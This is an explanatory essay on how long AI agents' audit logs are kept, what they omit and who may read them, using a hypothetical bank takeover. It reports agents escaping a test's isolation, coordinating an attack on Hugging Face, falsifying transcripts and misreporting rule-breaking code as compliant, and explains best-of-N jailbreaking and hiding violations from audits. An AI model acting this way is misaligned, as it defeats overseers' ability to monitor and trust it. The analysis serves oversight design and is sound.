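Agents handle more secrets than most software. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on its user's computer, and three similar systems. Such an agent needs keys to paid services, passwords to the user's accounts and access to local files. Its internal stream of messages typically contains every instruction, tool call, result and piece of intermediate reasoning, including sensitive data that nobody meant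 to display. A log that copies the whole stream may copy the passwords too. If the entry for the price download includes the bank's password for the data service, a thief who reads it can log in as the bank.

Bruce Schneier, who helped design the 1998 scheme for protecting logs after a break-in, called data a "toxic asset" in a 2016 essay. He argued that companies should keep less of it because many people want it and it is hard to secure. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, applies the same principle to chatbots in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*: "You don't retain the data for longer than you need it for."

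Encryption protects records well against thieves, but a court can order whoever holds the key to decrypt them. A company can't hand over records it doesn't have. In 2016, a federal grand jury in Virginia demanded information about users of Signal, the encrypted messaging service. Signal's developers replied that they could supply only an account's creation time and the date it last connected.

Signal shows that keeping little data protects users from lawful demands for it as well as unlawful ones. But messaging is an easier case than agents, because users have their own copies of the messages and nobody needs Signal to explain a decision. If an agent rejects a customer's loan application, the customer may need an explanation.

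### What the providers keep

Zero retention usually means the provider stores neither the customer's prompts nor the model's replies after the model answers. Providers offer it to approved business customers, and OpenAI never extended it to consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Short retention usually means 30 days. The table combines OpenAI's terms, which its chief operating officer set out in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (Lightcap, 2025), with Anthropic's terms for its most capable models, set out in *Covered Models*.

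| Service | What the provider stores |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Chats until the user deletes them, then for up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Chats for as long as the customer's administrators choose, then for up to 30 days |
| OpenAI's API, standard terms | Prompts and replies for 30 days |
| OpenAI's API, zero retention | No prompts or replies, except images flagged as possible child abuse |
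| Claude Fable and Mythos, standard terms | Prompts and replies for at least 30 days |

All the limited retention periods have an exception for data the law requires the provider to keep. Zero retention can also cover less than a customer expects. Anthropic warns that it keeps files uploaded through one of its interfaces until the customer deletes them, regardless of the retention agreement. If the bank's agent uploaded Alder's letter that way, Anthropic would keep a copy.

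### How Anthropic withdrew zero retention and partly restored it

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic ended zero retention for its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, a version with extra safeguards. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the reasons, including that some attacks become visible only when someone compares many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. If each has a 1% chance, at least one of 300 will work about 95% of the time, and a monitor can't count the attempts if each prompt is deleted immediately.

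The rule also applied on other companies' clouds. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon blocked requests to Fable 5 unless the customer agreed to share data with the provider. Anthropic had predicted that the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. In August, OpenAI promised to keep offering zero retention for its own frontier models.

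Anthropic's compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta in November (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). Prompts and replies must still be kept for 30 days, but the customer can store them in its own cloud account and hold the encryption keys. Metz reports that Anthropic's software, run by the cloud company, occasionally scans the stored data for 15 minutes. If it finds signs of an attack, the customer gets an alert with details of the conversations, and Anthropic gets an alert without access to the conversations. For a limited time, eligible customers may also use the Fable models with zero retention, but this exception doesn't cover Mythos.

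OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which it began to roll out in September, works similarly. Automated systems look for patterns across a customer's interactions, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. The customer may share the conversations if it wants to appeal.

Both companies thus accept that detecting behaviour over time requires stored data, which Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), says is true of any system. These designs therefore reduce the data the provider holds much more than the total data kept. This suits a bank that fears a leak from its provider. But if the bank's leadership is misusing the agent, the detailed alert goes to the bank, and Anthropic's staff can't look at the conversation that triggered it.

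### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. It is meant to prevent even Apple's staff from reading a request, and to let outsiders check the software that enforces this. Apple's engineers described four steps in handling a request.

1. The device obtains the public keys of suitable servers, with each server's attestation of the software it is running.
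2. The device checks that this software appears in a public append-only log. If it doesn't, the device won't send that server anything it can read.
3. The device encrypts the request for the approved servers and sends it through a relay run by another company, which hides the device's network address from Apple.
4. A server decrypts the request, returns the answer and deletes both. Staff have no way to log in remotely, and only predefined measurements and log entries can leave the server.

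The log resembles Certificate Transparency, but it records programs instead of certificates. Apple publishes the software images listed in the log, so researchers can look for hidden ways to store or copy requests. It also offers up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws. Outsiders can therefore check how the servers treat requests in general without seeing any particular request. They still have to trust Apple's chips, because the chips sign the attestations.

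The design protects users well, but nobody could later use the server to find out what an agent had done or why. The bank could protect users and still have an audit trail by running a model on such servers and keeping its own log elsewhere.

Altman announced a closed test of a similar OpenAI system for businesses, Private Inference, on 25 November 2026, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). It processes prompts in isolated hardware so that they stay hidden from OpenAI even while the model works on them. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI's Sai Deep Tetali argues that such techniques can support strong safeguards as well as privacy. That is plausible for automatic checks, but an investigator still needs records to reconstruct what an agent did.

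### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied millions of articles to train its models. The Times and other plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence that the models reproduce their work. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output it would otherwise have deleted. The programmer Simon Willison, in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, called this "very worrying" because the order covered temporary private chats and API output OpenAI had previously kept for only 30 days.

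The order applied to ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and to API customers without zero retention. According to Lightcap, it did not affect Enterprise customers or those with zero retention. OpenAI stored Enterprise conversations and would have had to preserve them if the judge had not excluded them, but it had nothing to preserve for customers with zero retention.

OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. Willison (2025) notes that the logs already saved remained accessible, and that OpenAI had to keep data from accounts the Times had flagged. In October, OpenAI said it was still storing limited user data from April to September, which only a small, audited legal and security team could open. It no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. So an American user who deleted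 a chat in May could not be sure in October that it was gone.

OpenAI said then that it would not give this data to the Times or the court. The disclosure dispute concerned 20 million older conversations, randomly sampled by OpenAI from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The news plaintiffs had first asked for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, but later wanted to search them and release only the conversations involving the plaintiffs' work.

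In January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order to produce the entire sample. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* that the judge found three protections sufficient: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to the sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting how the evidence could be used.

In a brief filed in July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) alleged that OpenAI had removed so much from the sample it gave them that the sample was "unusable". They also alleged that OpenAI had deleted billions of conversations, or compressed them so that nobody could search them, and that deletions had continued after the preservation order. OpenAI denied violating the order, according to *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026).

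A provider's promise to delete data therefore holds only until a court orders the data kept, as OpenAI's exception for legal duties already implied. If Birch's shareholders sued over the takeover, a court could likewise suspend the bank's deletion schedule, leaving years of unrelated client secrets in the log. But the order could not recover entries the bank had already destroyed.

### A duty to log and a duty to erase

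In the EU, the AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems, while the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what organisations may keep about people.

| | AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | High-risk systems, such as those that score people's credit or filter job applicants | Data about identifiable people |
| What to record | Events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, logged automatically throughout its lifetime (Article 12) | Only data necessary for a stated purpose |
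| How long to keep it | At least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | In identifiable form, no longer than the purpose requires |
| Erasure on request | No general right | Yes, with exceptions that include legal duties and legal claims |

Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* says that Article 12 prescribes no format and doesn't use the word "tamper-proof". The author, who is building a tool that signs agents' logs, argues that a log has no value as evidence if somebody could have changed it unnoticed. This is too strong, since courts often accept ordinary business records, but it is a fair warning to a company that expects a dispute. The Act would probably not require the Alder log, because takeover advice isn't on its list of high-risk uses, although the article tells developers that their agent is probably high-risk. The Act would require a log for an agent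 that assesses personal loans.

Companies have more time than the article suggests. The National Law Review reported that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and, for AI in certain regulated products, to 2 August 2028. Two draft standards, prEN 18229-1 on logging and human oversight and ISO/IEC DIS 24970 on AI system logging, could specify the logging in more detail, but neither was complete in the spring of 2026.

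The two laws conflict less than the table suggests. The AI Act's retention rule applies unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise, and the GDPR lets an organisation refuse erasure when it has a legal duty to keep the data. A bank could therefore keep the log of a rejected loan application for the required six months even if the applicant objected. After that, it would need another reason to keep the log, such as a pending complaint. The GDPR also doesn't protect company secrets unless they are personal data, so it covers the trader's question but not Birch's offer price.

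### Destroying the content and keeping the commitment

Removing an entry breaks the chain of a tamper-evident log, so engineers propose to keep the content outside the chain, much as aiAuthZ does.

1. The recorder puts only a commitment to each entry in the log. It stores the content and the random number separately, encrypted with a key for that entry.
2. When the retention period ends, or somebody validly demands erasure, the bank destroys the content and the random number, or the key to both, along with all backups.
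3. The commitment stays, so the log still verifies and an auditor can see that an entry once existed.

The zero-knowledge example shows why this can work. The commitment 12 stood for recipient 4 and the random number 9, but recipient 5 with the random number 2 also gives 12, and every other possible recipient has a matching number too. Once the 9 is gone, no amount of computing can recover the recipient from the 12. A salted hash is a little weaker in principle, because it relies on the hash function remaining secure. If the bank destroys only the key and leaves the encrypted content, a forgotten copy of the key could undo the erasure.

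Erasing a log entry removes evidence as well as risk. Suppose the bank has erased its entry for an e-mail its agent sent to a law firm, and the firm still has the e-mail. The firm can't prove that it was the intended recipient unless somebody kept the random value that was hashed with the entry, and anyone who kept that value could also use it to test guesses about the recipient. Without it, the auditor can prove only that something happened, and perhaps when.

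European regulators have only partly accepted this. In its 2018 guidance on blockchains, France's data protection authority, CNIL, wrote that destroying what is needed to verify a commitment brings people closer to an effective right of erasure, but it left open whether this was equivalent to erasing the data. The European Data Protection Board, in draft guidelines of April 2025, warned that encrypted or hashed personal data generally remains personal data. Both documents concern blockchains, and no regulator appears to have ruled on an agent's action log. A regulator might well be stricter with the bank, because the bank controls its own log and could delete whole months of it. The bank would do best to erase the contents of individual entries on request and also delete old sections of the log entirely.

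### When the missing record turns out to matter

People who want fuller records reply that nobody can examine what the operator didn't keep. The price download looks trivial until Birch's shares jump, so the bank can't know on the morning of the takeover which entries an investigator will need. Alerts are a poor substitute for full records. Gogia says that Private Safety Processing doesn't provide a forensic record, and that zero retention only moves the burden of investigation to the customer. Anthropic also argues in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that serious misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts.

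How long to keep records depends on how slowly problems come to light. Suppose the bank's agents produce 10,000 entries a day, and half of all problems surface within 60 days, half of the rest within the next 60, and so on.

| Retention period | Entries that one theft could expose | Problems that surface while the entries still exist |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 300,000 | 29% |
| Six months | 1.8 million | 88% |
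| One year | 3.7 million | 99% |
| Six years | 21.9 million | Nearly 100% |

On these assumptions, 30 days is too short for an audit log, and keeping everything for six years exposes twelve times as much data as keeping it for six months, for a modest gain. Real fraud may stay hidden much longer, which strengthens the case for keeping a few essential fields for years. The law may require the bank to keep some of them. American broker-dealers, for example, must keep their business e-mails for at least three years.

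Short retention also benefits a bank with something to hide, so someone other than the managers under scrutiny should approve the deletion schedule. The bank should also pause deletion of the relevant records as soon as it expects an investigation.

### What the bank could leave out

The bank could omit a good deal from its log without making an auditor's work much harder.

- Passwords and access keys: an auditor needs to know which key the agent used, so the log can hold an identifying number in place of the key.
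- Repeated text: an agent like those that Pirch and colleagues describe sends its growing list of messages to the model at every step. If each of eight steps adds one block of text, a recorder that saves the whole list every time stores 36 blocks, of which only eight are different. After 100 steps it has stored 5,050.
- Copies of documents: the deal folder already contains Alder's letter, so a version number and a commitment will do, provided that the folder keeps that version for as long as the log.
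- Data that anyone can obtain again: for Birch's share prices, the log needs the request and a commitment to the reply.
- Personal details unrelated to the action, such as the telephone numbers at the bottom of an e-mail.

The bank should keep times, approvals, recipients and refusals, because an auditor could not reliably reconstruct them from other records. It should also keep any text the agent read from untrusted sources. A web page with planted instructions may have changed by the time anyone investigates, and without the original text, investigators might not be able to explain the agent's behaviour.

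Whether to keep the agent's intermediate reasoning is harder to decide. It may repeat the offer price many times, but it can also show whether the agent was obeying the banker or a planted instruction. The bank could keep it for a few months, then delete it unless an alert or a complaint concerns that session. The offer price is already in the stored valuation, so the log needs only a commitment to it.

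## Does the log contain everything that happened?

An auditor cannot tell from the Alder log alone what the bank left out. The bank may have omitted only passwords and duplicate text, which the auditor doesn't need, or it may have omitted an e-mail to a rival bidder. A valid hash chain, signature or inclusion proof shows that nobody has changed a record since a certain moment, but not that the recorder logged every action or that the bank handed over every entry the auditor asked for.

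Nobody seriously disputes this limit of the cryptography, but people disagree about what can make up for it. Those who would let the operator keep the log think engineering can make it complete, because a log will contain every action if every action has to pass through a working recorder. Those who want outsiders to write the records reply that a bank with something to hide also runs the recorder, so it could leave actions out.

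### Four gaps

Something can be missing from an auditor's evidence in four ways, and each needs a different remedy.

| Gap | Example from the takeover | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| No recorder captured the action | The agent downloads the share prices through a program that nobody monitors | The data service's own record; monitoring of the bank's network |
| The recorder lost the entry before sealing it in the chain | The recorder crashes at 09:14 with the download still in memory | Numbers assigned before the action runs; heartbeats; an alarm when the number of entries drops |
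| The bank withheld the entry from the auditor | The log holds eight entries and the bank hands over seven | A witness's count; a custodian's copy; a search with a proof that nothing matching is missing |
| A true entry omits the telling detail | The log shows an e-mail at 10:31 but not who received it | Compulsory fields; the recipient's record; the stored text |

Cryptography is good at detecting withheld entries. An auditor can detect a shortened log by comparing its length with a witness's count, and can use Crosby and Wallach's searchable tree to detect when search results leave entries out.

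Protecting a finished log doesn't help auditors find actions that were never recorded. Escrow and access tiers only determine who can read the existing entries. Aggregate monitoring can even make matters worse, because a weekly count of unapproved e-mails omits any that weren't logged, so the bank's figures look better when the recorder fails.

A missing detail is harder to notice than a missing entry, so Nian and colleagues measure the two separately. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that have an entry, and record fidelity is the average share of the necessary fields that those entries contain. If the bank logged all eight actions but kept only two of seven necessary fields for each, coverage would be 100% and fidelity 29%.

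A log can also omit the history of an action. Suppose a policy check blocked the agent's first draft of the e-mail, and the agent changed the text and got approval on the second attempt. A log that showed only the successful e-mail would be accurate, but an auditor could not tell whether the agent had followed the rules or worked around them. Nian and colleagues suggest that the software might write a marker at the beginning and end of each phase of the work. A beginning marker without an end marker would show that something was missing. They still consider distinguishing a phase that never took place from one that nobody recorded an open problem.

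### Where to put the recorder

A recorder inside the agent's own program can capture the most, including the model's reasoning and the full content of every request, but whatever corrupts the agent can corrupt the recorder too. A gateway, a separate program between the agent and its tools, is safer. Aegis, the firewall that Nian and colleagues tested, works this way with 14 agent frameworks. It records allowed, blocked and pending calls as separate events, so the blocked first draft would appear in the log. In their tests, it stopped all 48 attacks they selected and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

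A gateway's log is complete only if the agent can't reach outside systems any other way. The bank can store the data service's password in the gateway, so that the agent has to go through the gateway to download prices, and block any connection that bypasses it. A second recorder on the network can catch what the gateway misses. It may record only that 214 KB went to a certain address, but sometimes that is enough to reveal a problem. Infosecurity Magazine reports that during an evaluation at the UK's AI Security Institute, monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system through the anonymity network Tor, and staff contained the incident within an hour.

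An agent's own account of its actions can be unreliable even when those actions are logged outside its reach. In the coding experiments in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), the researchers kept a record of every action outside the isolated environment where the agents worked, so the agents could not tamper with it. Still, 22% of the agents' reports described rule-breaking code as compliant. Kimi K3 clearly explained the conflict with the rules in 84% of the cases in which it cheated, while Gemini 3.6 Flash never did.

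The bank should therefore take the recipient of an e-mail from the request itself, and label any explanation as the agent's own.

### Sequence numbers and heartbeats

Suppose the gateway numbers each action before the action runs. If the recorder loses the price download, the log jumps from 2 to 4, and an auditor knows that an entry is missing, though not what was in it. If the recorder instead assigns numbers when it writes the entries, the loss leaves no gap, because the valuation that came next becomes number 3.

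An auditor can't detect a loss at the end of the log from the entry numbers, because no later entry follows. To help expose such a loss, the recorder can send a heartbeat, a short signed message at fixed intervals, even when the agent is idle. At 10:35, for example, the recorder might report that it is running and that the last action was number 7. If the heartbeats go to an outside witness every minute and stop at 10:40, the auditor knows to ask what happened afterwards, a period that includes the trader's question at 10:52.

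The recorder can also keep running after part of the system has stopped sending it anything. OpenAI (2026) reported such a failure on its status page. In November 2025, the company split a large program into smaller services and left out a setting that one of them needed to publish audit logs. As a result, its log of administrative changes to customers' API accounts, such as new keys and users, lost events from that service until 19 February 2026. An unrelated fault had disrupted the monitoring, and OpenAI had no alarm for a drop in the number of entries. Customers reported the problem, and OpenAI fixed it about two hours after opening an incident.

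A hash chain over the surviving events would still have verified, and a heartbeat from the central log would have continued, so each service needs its own heartbeat and event count. OpenAI has since added monitoring for unexpected drops in each type of event. It could rebuild some lost entries from its databases, but without the information about who had made each change, and for some types of event it could recover only the latest change. It advised customers to consult their own identity and change records.

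In 2024, a fault in Microsoft's monitoring software left customers without part of their security logs from several cloud services for more than two weeks. In 2025, a security researcher reported that Microsoft's Copilot could summarise a file without leaving an audit record that it had read the file, and Microsoft fixed the fault.

These failures were apparently accidents, and the engineers' counts and alarms would probably have revealed most of the losses within days. But a bank that switched off a recorder on purpose could also switch off its alarms, unless the heartbeats went to someone outside the bank.

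### Comparing independent records

An auditor can estimate how many e-mails the bank sent by comparing two records of them, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose the bank's log for one month lists 90 e-mails to a group of law firms, the firms' own records list 80, and 72 appear in both.

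1. The bank's log contains 72 of the 80 e-mails that the firms recorded, or 90%.
2. If the log is equally good at capturing the rest, its 90 e-mails are 90% of the total, so the agents sent about 100.
3. The two records together contain 90 + 80 − 72 = 98 different e-mails, so about two appear in neither.

This estimate assumes that the two records miss e-mails independently. If an agent used an unmonitored account to write to somebody who deletes everything, neither record would include those e-mails, and the true total would be higher than estimated. The comparison therefore measures careless omissions better than deliberate concealment.

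### What investigators could reconstruct after the Hugging Face attack

The July attack on Hugging Face shows why it is important to have several records. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with the ExploitGym benchmark. It intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board inside an internal software package store, and about 700 joined the attack.

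By 16 July, when Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and could map which credentials the attackers had touched, but it did not know whose model was behind the attack. The company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers only the actions that it was "able to recover". Hugging Face was partly lucky, because the agents had used an outside computer as a base and the company retrieved some of their logs from it while stopping the intrusion. It then matched those logs with the ones from its own platform.

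The two companies identified the source of the attack by comparing evidence. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), on 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside account where the agents had stored material. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

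One earlier warning came on 27 June, when an alert led OpenAI staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, and a more complete log would not have corrected that decision.

OpenAI later let in three outside reviewers, who had much richer records. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked from 1.2 million message-board entries, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. They also had transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

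Hugging Face inferred from the actions it had recovered that the attacker wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the agents' reasoning that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, since many were convinced that their task was impossible. Hugging Face's record of the actions may have been accurate, but it lacked the detail needed to identify the motive. This strengthens the case for keeping an agent's reasoning for a few months.

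Wijk and colleagues also estimated how much activity they were missing. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But the transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of it, partly because resets had wiped some agents' recent history. With a sample of 100, such an estimate could easily be off by five or six percentage points. It also doesn't cover messages that agents exchanged elsewhere, which the investigators believe were a small minority.

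The transcripts did not include times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them. They tested their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.

OpenAI also decided what the investigators received. It first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this set, it supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators said OpenAI cooperated well, but they could not search its systems themselves. Tracing messages back to transcripts could help them notice a withheld transcript, but the message board's contents also came from OpenAI.

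Agents can alter records within their reach. Wijk and colleagues found small, obvious falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts, but OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. It is unclear how to reconcile the two findings unless those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators read.

An audit can miss things even when the log is complete. Many of the transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents for most of the reading. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and nobody noticed for some time.

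### Recovering what nobody logged

As further evidence about missing records, Nian and colleagues used a program to scan six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, for security flaws. It reported 617 findings and rated 269 critical. Nearly two thirds concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the language model.

The scan did not count missing log entries. Nian and colleagues argue that software with such basic flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, which is plausible but only indirect evidence that entries are missing. The scan's total may also be too high. When they ran a later version of the same program on OpenClaw, automatic sorting classified 90% of its 680 findings as probable false alarms.

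Their second kind of evidence comes from experiments on text that has lost its log. Several agents write parts of a document, and the software slightly shifts each agent's choice of words according to a secret key. Anyone with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which passage. With four to six agents, the method assigned about 82% to 87% of tokens (the small units of text that models produce) to the right agent. In a harder test without any agent names, it was right only 22% to 24% of the time, compared with 0% to 4% for the other methods tested.

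That could help the bank find out whether the agent or its sub-agent wrote a particular sentence in Alder's offer letter, but it can't show that anyone sent or approved the letter. Nian and colleagues accept that no later analysis can restore a field that left no trace, and that signing a log can't show that nobody changed it before it was signed. They also developed all the tools they tested.

Outside records can fill such a gap only until they are deleted. Infosecurity Magazine reports that an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June, and that Services Australia learned of it on 10 September. If the agency had kept its access logs for only 30 days, it would have lost the relevant entries almost two months before learning of the access.

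### Why more audits can lead to better hiding

Random audits might compensate for an imperfect log, because an agent that never knows when somebody will check has a reason to behave. In a working paper of October 2026, Joshua Gans and Richard Holden model when this works. According to Market Business News, they assume that a provider sets the agent's objective and decides when to inspect its actions. In the model, the agent can follow the authorised path or break the rules and spend effort hiding the evidence, and some types of agent are harder to deter than others.

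In an invented example, three agents could gain 1, 3 and 5 points by breaking a rule, and the penalty for getting caught is 20 points. An audit always exposes an unhidden violation. For 2 points of effort, an agent can hide the violation so that an audit exposes it only one time in five.

| | 10% of actions audited | 30% of actions audited |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of an open violation | 0.1 × 20 = 2 | 0.3 × 20 = 6 |
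| Expected cost of a hidden violation | 2 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 2.4 | 2 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 |
| Who breaks the rule | The agents that gain 3 and 5, openly | Only the agent that gains 5, in hiding |
| Chance of catching each violation | 10% | 6% |

Tripling the audits halves the number of violations but cuts the expected number of discoveries by 70%, so a bank that looked only at discoveries would think the problem had almost disappeared.

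According to Market Business News, rare audits can deter every type of agent in the model if evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent doesn't learn beforehand which actions the provider will audit, and the provider can make the penalty large enough. In the example, auditing 1% of actions would be enough with a penalty of more than 1,500 points. But if the agent could destroy all the evidence for 2 points of effort, no penalty would stop the agent that gains 5 points. This favours records that the agent can't reach, such as those kept by the data service and the law firm.

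The model is a theory about incentives and doesn't establish that trained agents weigh penalties this way, but the Hugging Face incident fits it fairly well. The agents tried to falsify their transcripts because they expected a check on how they had obtained their answers. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had not set up that check.

OpenAI could have removed this motive by telling the agents that nobody would detect cheating. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), which models the incident mathematically, notes that OpenAI would then not have known whether the agents had cheated, even though it ran the tests to learn what they would do.

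Gans and Holden's suggestion of giving agents credit for stopping looks more useful. An agent that earns points only for finishing, and can at worst lose those points for cheating, has nothing to lose by cheating on an impossible task. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that no model had solved. Credit for reporting that a task was impossible would have given those agents an alternative to cheating.

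The choice of what to audit can also reward silence. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines audits of the reasons that models give for their decisions, but the mathematics applies to logs as well. Suppose the bank can check k actions and chooses them in proportion to a risk score, p, that the agent gives each one:

chance of checking action j = k × pⱼ / (sum of all scores)

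If the bank checks one action, and the agent gives the e-mail a score of 6 and the other actions a total of 6, the e-mail has a one in two chance of being checked. If the agent lowers the e-mail's score to 1, the chance drops to one in seven, and with a score of 0 the bank never checks it. A bonus for each reported risk would remove the incentive to stay silent but encourage the agent to report risks that don't exist. The bank would do better to draw the sample at random or let the gateway calculate the scores.

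### What a 2% sample catches

If an auditor checks each log entry with a probability of 2%, independently of the others, the chance of finding at least one of n violations is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

The chance is 2% with one violation and about 64% with 50. It takes 149 violations to reach 95%, and by then the first client's secret has already leaked.

The 64% figure also depends on the auditor recognizing every violation it checks and on the violations being spread out in the log. If the agents hide violations so that a check reveals only one in five, the chance of finding any of the 50 falls to about 18%. If the auditor samples whole sessions instead of single entries and all 50 violations took place in one session, the chance falls to 2%. The chance of finding violations that were never logged is zero, however large the sample.

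A random sample is therefore reasonable for small, frequent lapses, such as late approvals, but it gives almost no protection against a single e-mail to a rival bidder.

### Testing the log with seeded actions

An auditor could settle much of the dispute for a particular log by testing it with seeded actions. A tester has the bank's agents carry out harmless actions at random times, keeps a private list of them, and doesn't tell the people who run the log. The auditor later asks for the matching entries. If the tester seeds 59 actions and the log captures only 95% of such actions, the chance that all 59 appear is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. Finding all 59 would therefore be good evidence that the log captures more than 95%. To show that it captures more than 99% with the same confidence, the auditor would need 299 seeded actions, all of them logged.

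The tester can design seeds to test each gap. Some should use unusual tools, in case no recorder covers them, and some should run during software updates, when OpenAI's entries began to disappear. The auditor can request others by searching for a recipient's name, which tests whether the bank returns every match and whether the entries contain the name at all.

The bank could also plant bait. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* quotes an earlier newsletter in which Gans recommends honeytokens, false pieces of information that alert defenders when an attacker uses them. The bank might put a worthless password in an invented deal folder that no honest task requires. If somebody tried to use the password and the log had no entry for opening the folder, the bank would know that someone had opened a folder they shouldn't have and that the log was incomplete.

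Seeds work only if the bank can't recognise them, because otherwise a dishonest bank could log every test and drop the entries it wanted to hide. Seeds also can't test actions that outsiders can't start or observe. The agent ran its valuation at 09:40 on the bank's own computers, and if it ran a second one for the head of the deal team, no seeded e-mail would reveal it.

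## Can access meant for auditors be kept from everyone else?

If the Alder log passed all these tests, the regulator could rely on it more, but a thief would also gain more by stealing it. Computer scientists have argued since the 1990s about whether an organisation can give authorised readers a way into secret data without letting others in. Some think it can't, because sooner or later somebody will steal or misuse the access. Others reply that most organisations already keep readable records that many employees could copy, so a log that opens only under controlled conditions would be an improvement. Since no company appears to have put an agent's log in escrow, both sides have to argue mainly from cases of wiretaps and intelligence databases.

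### The Clipper chip and key recovery

In 1993, the US government introduced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let the police listen with a court order. Two agencies each held half of every chip's key. A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the encryption without giving the police access. Each call began with a block of data that the police needed to find the key, and the receiving chip checked this block with a 16-bit checksum. The checksum had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random blocks until one passed, which Blaze expected to take about 42 minutes. The chip would then encrypt the call as usual, but the police could not use the block to find the key.

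The government then proposed that trusted companies hold copies of keys, but gave up in 2000 under pressure from industry and some of its allies. By then, Blaze and ten other specialists had argued in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) that any system with key escrow would be less secure, more expensive and harder to use than the same system without it. When the FBI's director and the British prime minister asked for access to encrypted messages and phones, all eleven specialists and four others concluded in *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) that the damage would now be even greater.

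One objection to such access is its complexity. A centre that holds keys for the police has to identify the officer, check the court order, match it to the right person and dates, recover the key, send it only to that officer and keep a record. In 1997, more than 17,000 American agencies might have made such requests, and the government wanted answers within two hours, day or night. Clipper had flaws even though it came from the National Security Agency (NSA), perhaps the most skilled cryptographic organisation in the world. Flaws are also harder to find because the police normally use their access without the target's knowledge. When the NSA examined telephone exchanges that manufacturers had built to allow wiretapping, it found security problems in every one.

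Stored keys also attract thieves. Engineers would normally keep a very valuable key offline or split it among several holders, but Abelson and colleagues argued in 2015 that the police wanted access too quickly for either to be practical.

Escrow also undoes forward secrecy. Many messaging services destroy the key to each conversation afterwards, for the same reason that Schneier and Kelsey's recorder destroys its old keys. If the police must be able to read messages from the past year, somebody has to keep the means of recovering that year's keys, and a thief who steals it could read the same messages.

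Finally, it is unclear who should hold the keys when the sender, the recipient and the software company are in different countries. German companies might refuse to use a system that gave the American government access to their data, and China might demand access of its own.

These objections show that building in access adds risk, but not how much. We need cases to judge the size of the risk. Break-ins by outsiders call for different remedies from misuse by people who had permission.

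### Break-ins by outsiders

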